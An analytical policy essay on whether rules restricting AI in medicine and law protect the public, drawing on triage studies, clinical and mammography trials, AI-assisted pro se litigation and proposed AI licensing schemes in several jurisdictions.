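Suppose that of every 100 tenants with a good defence to eviction, 90 raise it if they have a lawyer, 60 if they ask a chatbot and 20 if nobody helps them. The chatbot's error rate is 40 percent whoever uses it, but the effect of banning it depends on what help a tenant would get instead. A ban protects tenants who would hire a lawyer and harms those who would have no help, because they are three times as likely to raise their defence with the chatbot as without it.

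Whether an AI's error rate is a reason for or against a rule depends on what the user would have had instead: a professional, another source such as a search engine, or no help. Even a chatbot that is right 99 percent of the time does harm if it draws people away from a nurse who is right more often. The Therabot trial compared a chatbot with a waiting list, while Doctronic compared its AI with physicians, so their results measure different things.

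### Who would otherwise get no help

For many legal problems, the alternative to AI advice is no help at all. The Legal Services Corporation found in its 2022 survey that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. They sought help for only about a quarter of those problems. Medical care is easier to get, but in 2025 polling by KFF, a health research organisation, 36 percent of American adults said they had skipped or postponed needed care because of cost in the past year.

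Many people already ask chatbots instead. OpenAI says about 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health advice. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* describes them as American adults, while other outlets say the figure is worldwide. A worldwide figure fits better with surveys that Bean, Payne and colleagues cite in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which found that one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least monthly. There seems to be no comparable count for legal questions, although court filings give some indication.

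### Models tested alone

The easiest way to test a model is to give it a written case and compare its answer with an expert's. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models with questions about breathing problems and scored 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 4.7 percent of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3 percent and Grok 4.1 in 13.3 percent. In the high-risk cases the rates were 8, 16 and 22 percent.

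With only 50 high-risk responses per model, ChatGPT's 8 percent error rate represents four mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 19 percent. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each chatbot triaged 112 written cases and rated its confidence. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. A sign-off rule that sent only the AI's uncertain cases to a clinician would have missed all 23.

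Some dangerous errors also leave nothing for a reviewer to notice. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists played patients and talked to an AI agent that had practised on simulated patients. The agent interviewed and diagnosed better than the same model without that practice. But in a separate test with deliberately difficult patients, it sometimes failed to ask the questions that would have uncovered a hidden crisis.

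Human triage is imperfect too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses' urgency ratings matched physicians' ratings for only 53 percent of about 1,500 patients. ChatGPT 4o's ratings matched for 76 percent and Grok 3's for 47 percent. Both models are now old, and the study used the physicians' ratings as the standard, so it didn't measure how often the physicians were wrong.

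### The 52 percent figure for ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, on 7 January 2026. Within seven weeks, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the service recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52 percent of emergencies. The researchers wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race, or whether relatives played down the symptoms, to get 960 responses.

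The 52 percent is 33 failures in 64 responses to four written cases about two patients. One had a worsening asthma attack and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of the 33 failures, 28 involved the asthma patient. In an extra test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage the patient in any of its 128 responses. Digital Health's headline about "over 50% of medical emergencies" is therefore far too general.

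The asthma failure was still serious. ChatGPT Health mentioned that carbon dioxide was rising in the patient's blood, an early sign of respiratory failure, but discounted this partly because he could still speak in full sentences. It also handled suicide risk inconsistently. A banner for the 988 crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of the 16 when the prompt added normal lab results.

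The error rate depends on how researchers ask for the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues required the chatbot to choose one of four lettered options, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave basic versions of the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17 percent of the time when they had to choose a lettered option and 50 percent when they answered a patient-style message in their own words.

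In every one of those free-text failures, the advice was to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring treated as less urgent than going to hospital immediately. Many of the answers also included advice to go sooner if the patient had some further sign. A real user could reply that they had it, but the test ended after one message. The test format explains only part of the problem, because the critics did not test ChatGPT Health itself and same-day care may be too late for someone who is struggling to breathe.

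### Ordinary people using a chatbot

Bean and colleagues ran the best-known test of how well people without medical training do when they ask AI for medical advice. They recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each a scenario to act out, such as being a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

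The models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given the full scenario directly, but people using the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The groups did not clearly differ in choosing what to do next, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

Information got lost between users and models in both directions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but only a third of the conditions they suggested were correct, and users could hardly tell which ones were. Two people described the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but chatbots ended up advising one to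 lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

This trial has the right comparator for a rule about public chatbots because it measures how well people do without one. However, the participants were healthy volunteers playing a part, and someone with a real headache might describe it better. All three models date from 2024 and have since been replaced, so the size of the gap may have changed. The researchers also repeated the test with software playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants and poorly predicted where humans would fail, which is a reason to be careful with any safety claim based on simulated users.

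The gap may be partly due to how the chatbots are designed. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 Fitbit users who described real symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before offering possible diagnoses, and were about 28 percent more accurate on average. Doctors have long relied on such interviews. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an outpatient study in which the referral letter and the patient's account alone led to the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

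Breda and colleagues, who work at Google, also found that their AI's lists of likely diagnoses were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. But those doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so the result doesn't show that the AI is more accurate than a doctor at an appointment. The accuracy figures come from the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a health care provider. The study did not measure whether users went on to get the right care, a step at which Bean and colleagues' participants often failed.

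### Clinicians using AI

A large trial in Kenya tested AI as a second check on a clinician's work. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries, so clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of these officers at 16 Penda Health clinics to work with or without an AI that read their notes and warned of possible mistakes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Michigan Public (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded.

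The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23 percent lower in the AI group, but the data were also compatible with no benefit. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a small improvement. Reviewers found no sign that the AI had harmed anyone.

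Experts who read 2,000 of the officers' records were more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used the AI. An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. A regulator looking only at those figures would have expected a clearer effect on patients than the trial found.

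The trial also shows that clinicians can reject good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and judged 92 percent of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only about 20 percent and ignored 23 percent. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72 percent of cases.

### Mammograms and the missing trial

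Breast screening is the clearest case of a sign-off rule that a large trial could test. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a qualified physician must interpret every mammogram in the United States, so a clinic can't let an AI clear a scan on its own, however accurate it becomes. To stay qualified, the physician must read at least 960 examinations every two years.

Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to ordinary mammography screening or screening with AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, January 2026). In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan for risk, and a second radiologist read only the riskiest ones. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, which the maker has since updated.

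Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, radiologists did 44 percent less reading.

These results support replacing many second readings with AI. They don't test the American rule, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. American clinics also generally use one radiologist where Swedish clinics use two, so they mostly can't make the saving found in Sweden. Testing the rule would mean letting the AI alone clear the scans it scored as safest, then counting the cancers it missed. American clinics can't gather that evidence in ordinary practice while the rule is in force.

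### Legal AI against lawyers

AI now does at least as well as lawyers on legal research questions. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared four AI products, including ChatGPT, with lawyers on about 200 questions of American law. The products scored 74 to 78 percent overall, and the lawyers 69 percent. Earlier results were worse. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Both companies have since changed their products, and OpenAI has replaced the version of ChatGPT that Vals tested.

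But a lawyer had already framed the questions in these tests. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that such tests miss what self-represented litigants need most, because these litigants often don't know which facts matter or what procedure requires of them. A tenant who doesn't mention her written complaint about the boiler may get a correct answer to the wrong problem, much as Bean and colleagues' participants did when they left out symptoms. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with people seeking legal advice.

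Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) tested how much a lawyer helps tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts court. All the tenants could get limited help, such as instruction in filling out forms, and the researchers randomly chose some to be offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about a third of the others. A chatbot is closer to the limited help than to the lawyer, and a similar experiment could offer a chatbot to a third group.

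Invented citations are the best-known legal error, but nobody knows how common they are. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. The list had passed 500 decisions by late 2025, with somewhat more involving self-represented litigants than lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts more than a dozen recent employment suits in which judges warned or punished self-represented workers over fake or misstated precedents. Both counts include only errors that were caught. To compare how often lawyers and non-lawyers make these errors, someone would have to check the citations in a random sample of filings from each group.

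### What happens to AI-written lawsuits

Self-represented litigants are filing far more federal cases than they used to. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that, excluding prisoners' cases, the self-represented share of civil suits stayed near 11 percent for almost two decades, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. The number of these self-represented suits rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 for 2026 as of May.

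AI is probably a large part of the reason more people are filing lawsuits without a lawyer, though the studies can't prove it. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that economic trouble also drives people into court, and that pro se filings rose nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013. But the recent rise is much steeper, and it is concentrated in cases such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work. It hardly appears in patent or securities cases.

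Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year they studied. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Kalish attributes a similar figure to filings by people without lawyers, but Shah and Levy's 18 percent doesn't describe that group alone, because their sample includes complaints that lawyers wrote.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked only at self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights cases and a mixed group of other cases under federal statutes. He flagged complaints with the even sentences and typical vocabulary of AI writing. Among complaints not written on a court form, the flagged share rose by about 14 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. He then compared flagged and unflagged complaints from that later period:

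| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won by the plaintiff, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. The difference in wins means little, since 6.4 percent is three wins out of 47, but the difference in dismissals is less likely to be due to chance. The table also doesn't show that AI made anyone's case weaker. People with poor claims may be the most likely to need a chatbot, because lawyers have turned them down. Some would never have sued without it, so their results should be compared with not suing at all.

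Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, before chatbots were common, according to a study cited in the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy find that the mix of outcomes has changed little since AI arrived. Among cases that ended within six months, the share that judges dismissed rose from about 60 to 63 percent, and the share that settled rose from about 20 to 23 percent. But because so many more people are suing, the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some defendants may have paid only to get rid of a weak claim, but others presumably owed the money, and some of those plaintiffs might not have collected it without AI.

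### Who pays for the errors

When a medical chatbot recommends too little care, the patient bears most of the harm, while recommending too much costs clinics and insurers money. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 65 percent of the responses about patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

Legal errors spread further, to people who never chose to use the chatbot. American litigants normally pay their own lawyers even when they win, so a company that defeats a meritless AI-written suit still loses money. Nippon Life's complaint is about that kind of cost. Kalish adds that Dela Torre's filings put unsupported accusations against one of the insurer's lawyers in the public record.

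Courts also have more work. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first six months than before AI, according to Shah and Levy. Part of the increase comes from a larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose, from about 17 to 23. Entries in cases with lawyers rose too, from about 18 to 22 or 23 per case, so lawyers are also giving judges more to read. Cases are not yet taking longer to finish, but federal courts can't hire more judges to keep up because Congress sets the number.

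Some of this extra work and expense doesn't come from error. When a tenant files an answer, a landlord who used to win by default has to pay a lawyer, and the judge has to read the answer. If the tenant says the boiler was broken and it was, the extra work comes from a truthful defence.

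## Licensing or approving the AI service itself

Most rules so far either bar AI from a profession's work or require a licence holder to approve what it does. A government can instead allow AI to do the work under stated conditions, as Utah's medical pilots do for one company at a time. A company might have to show how well its system performs, carry insurance and report errors, and it could lose its permission if the system performed badly. Several proposals would turn this into a general scheme, but they differ on who should hold the permission, who should grant it and who should pay when someone is harmed.

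### The Cicero Institute's bill

The most detailed proposal is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, whose founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir. The institute posted version 2.1 on 25 September 2026. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes that version's main terms, which match those of the August text, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026).

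The bill creates a new type of health care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The company that runs the AI holds the licence. At the highest level, its system may diagnose, treat and prescribe (except controlled drugs) without a human reviewing each case. A patient who reasonably relies on the service can sue the company much as she could sue a doctor. The bill would settle who has practised medicine when a program produces a diagnosis, which the older statutes leave open.

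Whether a service needs a licence depends on what it does and how ill the patient is. Advice about a chronic or non-urgent condition is exempt, even if the AI gives it directly to the patient. Advice about an emergency needs a licence only if people reasonably rely on it in place of independent clinical judgement. Much of what ChatGPT does would therefore stay unlicensed, although the Cicero Institute promotes the bill as a remedy for consumer apps with "zero oversight". The rule is also hard to apply, because an AI that misjudges how urgent a case is may also misjudge whether it needs a licence to give advice. ChatGPT Health, for example, mistook a severe asthma attack for a mild one.

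New companies normally start with a two-year provisional licence. To get a full licence, a company must show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty. Until then, the state's division director may limit the company to certain counties, cap its patient numbers or require physicians to review a set number of cases. The limits on place and numbers don't apply to patients whose physicians attest, for example, that they have several chronic conditions or can't see a clinician soon enough. These patients may gain the most from faster care, but mistakes are also most dangerous for them, and exempting them weakens limits meant to reduce the number of people exposed while the AI's error rate is unknown.

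The director has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if it needs a full ethics review. If he misses the deadline, the company can automatically get a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. This licence lasts at most 90 days, and it stops an agency from blocking a company by ignoring its application. But the company could treat patients for those three months before anyone had checked its evidence. An agency with a backlog like Utah's might miss several deadlines.

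Restricting AI providers as a group is harder than admitting them. The director needs the agreement of two-thirds of an advisory board to adopt a rule that materially narrows what providers can do or makes it materially harder for them to enter the market. He must also show substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy. The board has nine members: four clinicians, one member of the public and four people with expertise in fields such as health technology or ethics. A restriction needs six votes, so the clinicians and the public member can't approve one on their own. The director can loosen a rule without a vote, and he can still suspend a single company.

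The bill also caps the non-economic damages that injured patients can recover during the provisional period. These damages compensate for pain and other losses without a price, and each state would choose the amount of the cap. The cap doesn't apply in cases of gross negligence, and patients can still recover all their lost earnings and medical bills. It would matter most to children and retired people, who have few earnings to lose. Many states already cap such damages in suits against doctors, but this cap applies during the years when the least is known about the product.

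The bill requires companies to carry malpractice insurance, with suggested coverage of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, the same level as a doctor's. If an AI made the same mistake with 1,000 patients, $3 million would come to $3,000 each. The director could demand more, because the bill requires him to consider the number of patients.

A company can lose its licence if it falls below the standard of care or its annual reports show that the AI is getting worse. The company must keep a record of every version's decision logic for two years so that auditors can check it. This requirement exempts parts the company can't access, such as another firm's language model. An auditor could therefore read the company's instructions to the model but might be unable to rerun the model that gave the answer.

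The Cicero Institute's earlier memo, *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), promised that start-ups could launch "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". A state can't guarantee that, because federal law determines which software is a medical device. The bill itself doesn't authorize any conduct that federal law expressly prohibits.

### What happened in Idaho and Iowa

Neither Idaho nor Iowa passed its version. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 945* (2026) shows that lawmakers introduced the bill on 25 March and sent it to the House business committee, which took no further action. In Iowa, House lawmakers advanced a similar bill that month. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that a physicians' group objected to the lack of medical oversight and that only Cicero's lobbyist spoke in favour.

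Under the Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026), an 11-member board would have granted licences. Cicero's August text leaves the decision to the director. The bill may return in 2027, because the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates conservative model laws, has posted it as a draft. The *Clinical AI Services Act* would become official ALEC policy only after votes by a task force and ALEC's board.

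### Permission for one function

The American Medical Association, which opposes giving AI a physician's licence, published its own framework on 13 October 2026. The framework addresses which tasks an AI agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). It uses the word "licensure", but a footnote that Nonalgorithmic quotes defines this as authorisation to work "in a defined clinical capacity".

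Under the AMA's approach, a company whose AI is authorised to renew blood pressure drugs would need separate evidence before the AI could adjust a dose. Cicero's bill also ties a service to its tested uses, so the two approaches are more alike than the dispute over the word "provider" suggests. But Cicero's bill would give the licensee a provider's standing with insurers and bar other licensing boards from restricting the use of its services.

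Muoio (2026) reported in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the AMA followed with a brief on liability on 29 October. The brief assigns responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. A developer would be responsible for a faulty dosing formula, and a hospital for using the AI on patients it was not designed for. A physician would be responsible only for judgements she could meaningfully make.

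Placing liability on whoever could have avoided an error is a sensible way to reduce errors, and it also suits the AMA's members. The association had already said in 2023 that it would lobby to limit physicians' liability for using AI (HIT Consultant, 2023). The aim of reducing errors conflicts with the aim of protecting physicians if a hospital gives a physician a minute to check each answer. If the hospital pointed out that she had approved an answer, she could reply that she had no meaningful chance to judge it.

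### Exams and a residency for AI

Two groups of academics have proposed licensing clinical AI in stages, as states license doctors. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and three co-authors published their proposal in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. Alon Bergman, also at Pennsylvania, published a similar plan with Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel in *JAMA* in April 2026.

In an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, Bergman described how an AI might be licensed to provide primary care at a rural clinic. It would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three steps of the national medical licensing exam. Then, like a new doctor in residency, it would work under supervision, with clinicians reviewing its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for set tasks in that setting, such as taking histories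 and recommending next steps. It would have to renew the licence every year or two.

The exam would probably exclude very few systems, since language models have scored well above the pass mark on such questions since 2023. It also doesn't measure how well a service works when patients use it directly. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, models working alone identified conditions far more often than ordinary people using them did. The residency is a better test, provided the reviewers see more than what the AI asked about.

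| | Cicero bill | AMA framework and brief | Academic proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets permission | A company, as a health care provider | A defined clinical function | An AI system, for set tasks |
| Who decides | A state official | Lawmakers and regulators | A new federal office or board |
| Evidence | Performance at least equal to a prudent human's | Evidence for the function, then continued performance | Exams, then supervised cases |
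| Who pays for harm | The company, with a temporary cap | Whoever could have prevented it | Supervisor and hospital at first; the developer as autonomy grows (Bressman) |
| How permission ends | Suspension or revocation by the official | Performance no longer supports it | Expiry, suspension or revocation |

Bressman's liability rule, which Penn LDI sets out, makes the developer liable as the AI gains autonomy. It also gives the developer a reason to keep a nominal supervisor in place to share the blame. Bressman and his co-authors also propose publishing a database of disciplined models, which would help hospitals avoid a product that had failed elsewhere.

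Bergman wants Congress to make the federal certificate binding on states, which would still control scope of practice and supervision. Developers would then take one national test instead of fifty state tests. Cicero's bill would also reduce duplication, but by generally requiring states to accept a comparable licence from another state unless the issuing state's rules are materially less protective. A company could then get its first licence wherever approval was easiest and rely on other states not to examine the issuing state's rules closely.

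### England's short list and Garfield AI

England has less need for a special licence for legal AI because it reserves much less work for lawyers. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, applying for probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Ordinary legal advice is not on the list, so a chatbot can tell a tenant which defence fits her facts without anyone practising law illegally. Parliament separately restricts immigration advice, the field in which American officials in Rhode and Ricca's study recalled nearly all the serious harm.

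In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English law firms, authorised the company behind Garfield AI as a law firm. Garfield needed permission because it helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Prices started at £2 for a polite reminder letter. The client must approve each step. The system may not propose case law, which removes the best-known source of invented citations. Named solicitors are accountable for the work, and the company must carry insurance like any other law firm.

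The firm holds the authorisation, so the regulator did not have to create a new kind of provider. Clients can complain about the firm as they would about any solicitor, and the regulator can withdraw its permission. But the regulator approved the firm's safeguards before the firm had a record of results, so the approval is not evidence that Garfield's claims succeed as often as a solicitor's. Most American states would forbid the arrangement if a non-lawyer owned part of the firm.

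### Japan's guideline on contract review

Japan has accommodated legal AI by clarifying its existing law. Article 72 of the Attorney Act forbids non-lawyers from handling legal cases for payment. In 2022 the justice ministry said that AI contract review might violate the article, which alarmed companies already selling such software. In August 2023 the ministry published a guideline on how far the prohibition extends.

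Under the guideline, a service breaks Article 72 only if the provider seeks payment, the matter is a legal case of the kind the article covers, and the software does legal work such as giving an expert opinion. Reviewing a routine supply contract usually involves no dispute, so a company can sell that service, but a settlement after an accident does involve one. Software can point out where a clause's wording differs from a template, but explaining the legal risk in a customer's own circumstances may count as legal work. A provider can also comply by selling to lawyers who check the output themselves.

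This approach costs companies little, and they learn before launch what they may sell. But it requires no evidence that the software works well, and it helps businesses with routine contracts much more than it helps tenants, whose questions usually begin with a dispute.

### American proposals for legal AI

The National Center for State Courts' policy paper *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (August 2025) called for changes to the rules on unauthorized practice of law (UPL). Butler (2026) lists the options in *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations*: permitting purpose-built legal tools that meet set requirements, testing them in regulatory sandboxes, or limiting UPL to human conduct.

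The first option is a safe harbour, a promise that companies that meet its conditions won't face a UPL case. Colin Rule, who runs the dispute-resolution company ODR.com, told a webinar that he once left a state's market as soon as its bar sent him a letter. "Clarity is what I need most," he said. A safe harbour would give him that, and the state could ask for testing and error reports in return.

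Limiting UPL rules to humans would be simpler but would leave the state with less control. Markovich (*Scaling Justice*, 2025) argues that consumer-protection and product-liability law already provide strong safeguards. But like malpractice suits, those laws do little for a debtor who never learns that he had a defence. A related Thomson Reuters article proposes keeping UPL rules for people who represent others in court and applying consumer-protection law to software.

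### Whom the conditions protect

Cicero's bill says oversight must not serve "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Nonalgorithmic points out that the damages cap, the two-thirds rule and the insurance provisions serve the interests of AI companies. The August text also does not bar people who work for those companies from serving on the board. If they held all four technology and ethics seats, they could block any general restriction.

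The bill might also keep out small AI companies. Each applicant needs a surety bond of at least $50,000, malpractice insurance and money set aside to transfer patients' data if it closes. A company with an autonomous product also needs a physician as medical director. In *House Bill 945*, written for the free-market Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2026) criticised the Idaho version for creating such barriers. Most of them have a clear purpose, since a company can fail and leave its customers stranded, as SmileDirectClub did. The two-thirds rule would make it harder for licensed companies to persuade the regulator to raise the barriers later, though they could still lobby the legislature.

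The academics' proposed federal office would depend on fees from developers, which large companies can pay more easily than small ones. There might be nobody to pay for licensing a free model that anyone can download, even if it performed well. Bressman warned states against "letting model developers set the terms", and a federal office would face the same risk.

A safe harbour for purpose-built legal tools could favour their makers over companies whose general chatbots do the same work for free. Thomson Reuters, whose research institute worked on these proposals with the National Center for State Courts, sells legal AI. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but a tool should qualify on its test results, whether or not it was built only for law.

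Professions can also set standards so high that they work like a ban. A rule that an AI must match a physician would keep a less capable AI out of a county with no physician, even if it would be much better than no care. Nathanael Player, who directs the Utah courts' self-help centre, said the test in the state's legal sandbox was whether a service was better than "the absolute nothing that people currently have". That standard would let the AI into the county, but it would be too low for a city where patients might leave good doctors to use it. A regulator could use the lower standard for licences that are valid only where people lack care.

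An AI company also cannot meet a condition if the law forbids the necessary test, as the American rule on mammograms does in ordinary practice. A supervised trial period, which both Cicero and the academics propose, would allow that test. Regulators can still ask more of an AI company than of a doctor, since one faulty update could reach all its patients at once. That risk is a good reason to require more insurance and a quick way to switch the system off, but a poor reason to keep requiring a physician to approve every decision after the AI has passed a fair test of working without that approval.

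## How to tell a safety rule from a protective one

A rule that keeps AI out of a profession may prevent harm, and it nearly always helps the people who already sell the service. Most of the disputed rules probably do some of both, so knowing what their supporters intended doesn't help much in telling them apart. A better test is whether a rule prevents enough harm to justify the burden it puts on the public. Governments developed ways to assess this long before chatbots existed. They designed them for human newcomers, such as midwives and massage therapists, but most of their questions also apply to software.

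### Tests that governments already use

*Directive (EU) 2018/958* (2018) requires member states to justify a new restriction on a regulated profession before they adopt it. A state has to identify the risk and explain why existing law, such as consumer protection or product safety law, doesn't deal with it. It must check whether it treats similar risks similarly elsewhere, and whether a less restrictive rule would work. It also has to consider the effect on quality and consumer choice, and any technology that changes the knowledge gap between professionals and customers. The state bears the burden of proof and can't rely on purely economic reasons.

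The directive also suggests that a protected title or a public register should be enough when the risk falls on the customer alone and customers can reasonably decide for themselves whether they want a qualified professional. It suggests that states reserve work for a profession when the risks are serious, such as those to public health.

In a survey for the European Commission's *On the implementation of Directive (EU) 2018/958* (2024), 12 of the 24 member states that replied described cases in which the directive's proportionality test had helped to block, change or deter a disproportionate rule. The figure counts states rather than rules, and the Commission could not check the replies. The Commission also examined the assessments of 112 new or amended requirements and often found no supporting evidence. It took action against 23 states for writing the directive into national law badly.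 Twenty of them had applied the test to too few rules, mainly by leaving out those made by parliaments or professional associations, which a profession can influence most easily.

The American counterpart is the sunrise review, in which a state agency or committee examines a proposed licence before the legislature acts on it. The Washington State Legislature's *Regulation of Health Professions* sets three conditions for regulating a new health profession: unregulated practice can clearly harm the public, the public would benefit from an assurance of skill, and no other method would protect people as well and more cost-effectively. The statute ranks the possible remedies from least to most restrictive, starting with stricter civil and criminal penalties, followed by inspection, registration, certification and licensing. Lawmakers are supposed to choose the least restrictive one that works.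 Inspection can include regulating the business that provides a service instead of its employees, which would suit AI companies well.

*Too Many Licenses* (Sanchez, Pohl and Knepper, 2022) covers 494 sunrise reviews from 15 states between 1985 and 2017. About 80 percent did not recommend a licence. Legislatures declined to enact 189 of 273 licences that reviewers had not recommended. They enacted the other 84, on average eight years after the review. Some of the 189 would have failed anyway, so the reviews don't account for all of them. The Institute for Justice, which published the study, also campaigns against licensing laws.

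A review's reliability depends on how thoroughly the reviewers investigate. Colorado's reviewers take at least ten months, search for complaints themselves and interview patients as well as practitioners. They recommended a new licence in 8 percent of reviews. Arizona's legislative committees usually decide after one or a few meetings, using evidence from interested parties. They recommended a new licence in 61 percent. Legislatures may also reject good advice. Georgia's reviewers advised against licensing lactation consultants in 2013, but the legislature licensed them in 2016, and it took a lawsuit to remove the licence.

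In Washington, sunrise reviews cover professions that want to be regulated for the first time and licensed professions that want a wider scope of practice. Nurses who ask the state to keep software out of nursing are asking for neither, so a ban on AI could apparently pass without a review. Even when a review takes place, its recommendations are "advisory only", according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Sunrise Reviews* page.

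The FTC gives states similar advice. In January, Edwards (2026), then acting head of its policy planning office, wrote to a Mississippi senator about a bill to let nurse-midwives deliver low-risk babies without a physician's agreement. He suggested asking whether the safety claims rest on credible evidence, whether a less restrictive rule would protect patients, and what the bill's opponents stand to gain. In 2018, the FTC also supported a Nebraska bill that would allow licensing only to protect against "present, significant, and substantiated harms", according to LexBlog.

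Edwards lists many earlier letters on the same subject but doesn't say how many changed a bill. Such advice can work, though. Virginia's legislature let nonlawyers keep handling property closings after federal officials questioned the bar's 31 examples of harm.

### Six questions to ask about a rule

These tests lead to six questions about a rule on AI:

1. Does the rule address a specific harm, and has anyone measured how often it happens? "AI is unproven" is too vague to test. "Software renews a blood thinner without a recent kidney test" is specific enough.
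2. Would a milder rule prevent the harm, such as disclosure, compulsory insurance or testing before launch?
3. Do people who do the same work face the same standard?
4. May licence holders use the same tool freely? If they may, they should be adding something to it, such as a check that catches errors.
5. Can good performance earn permission? The EU directive asks whether people can qualify for a profession by alternative routes, and for software the obvious route is a fair test.
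6. Who asked for the rule, and who would lose money without it?

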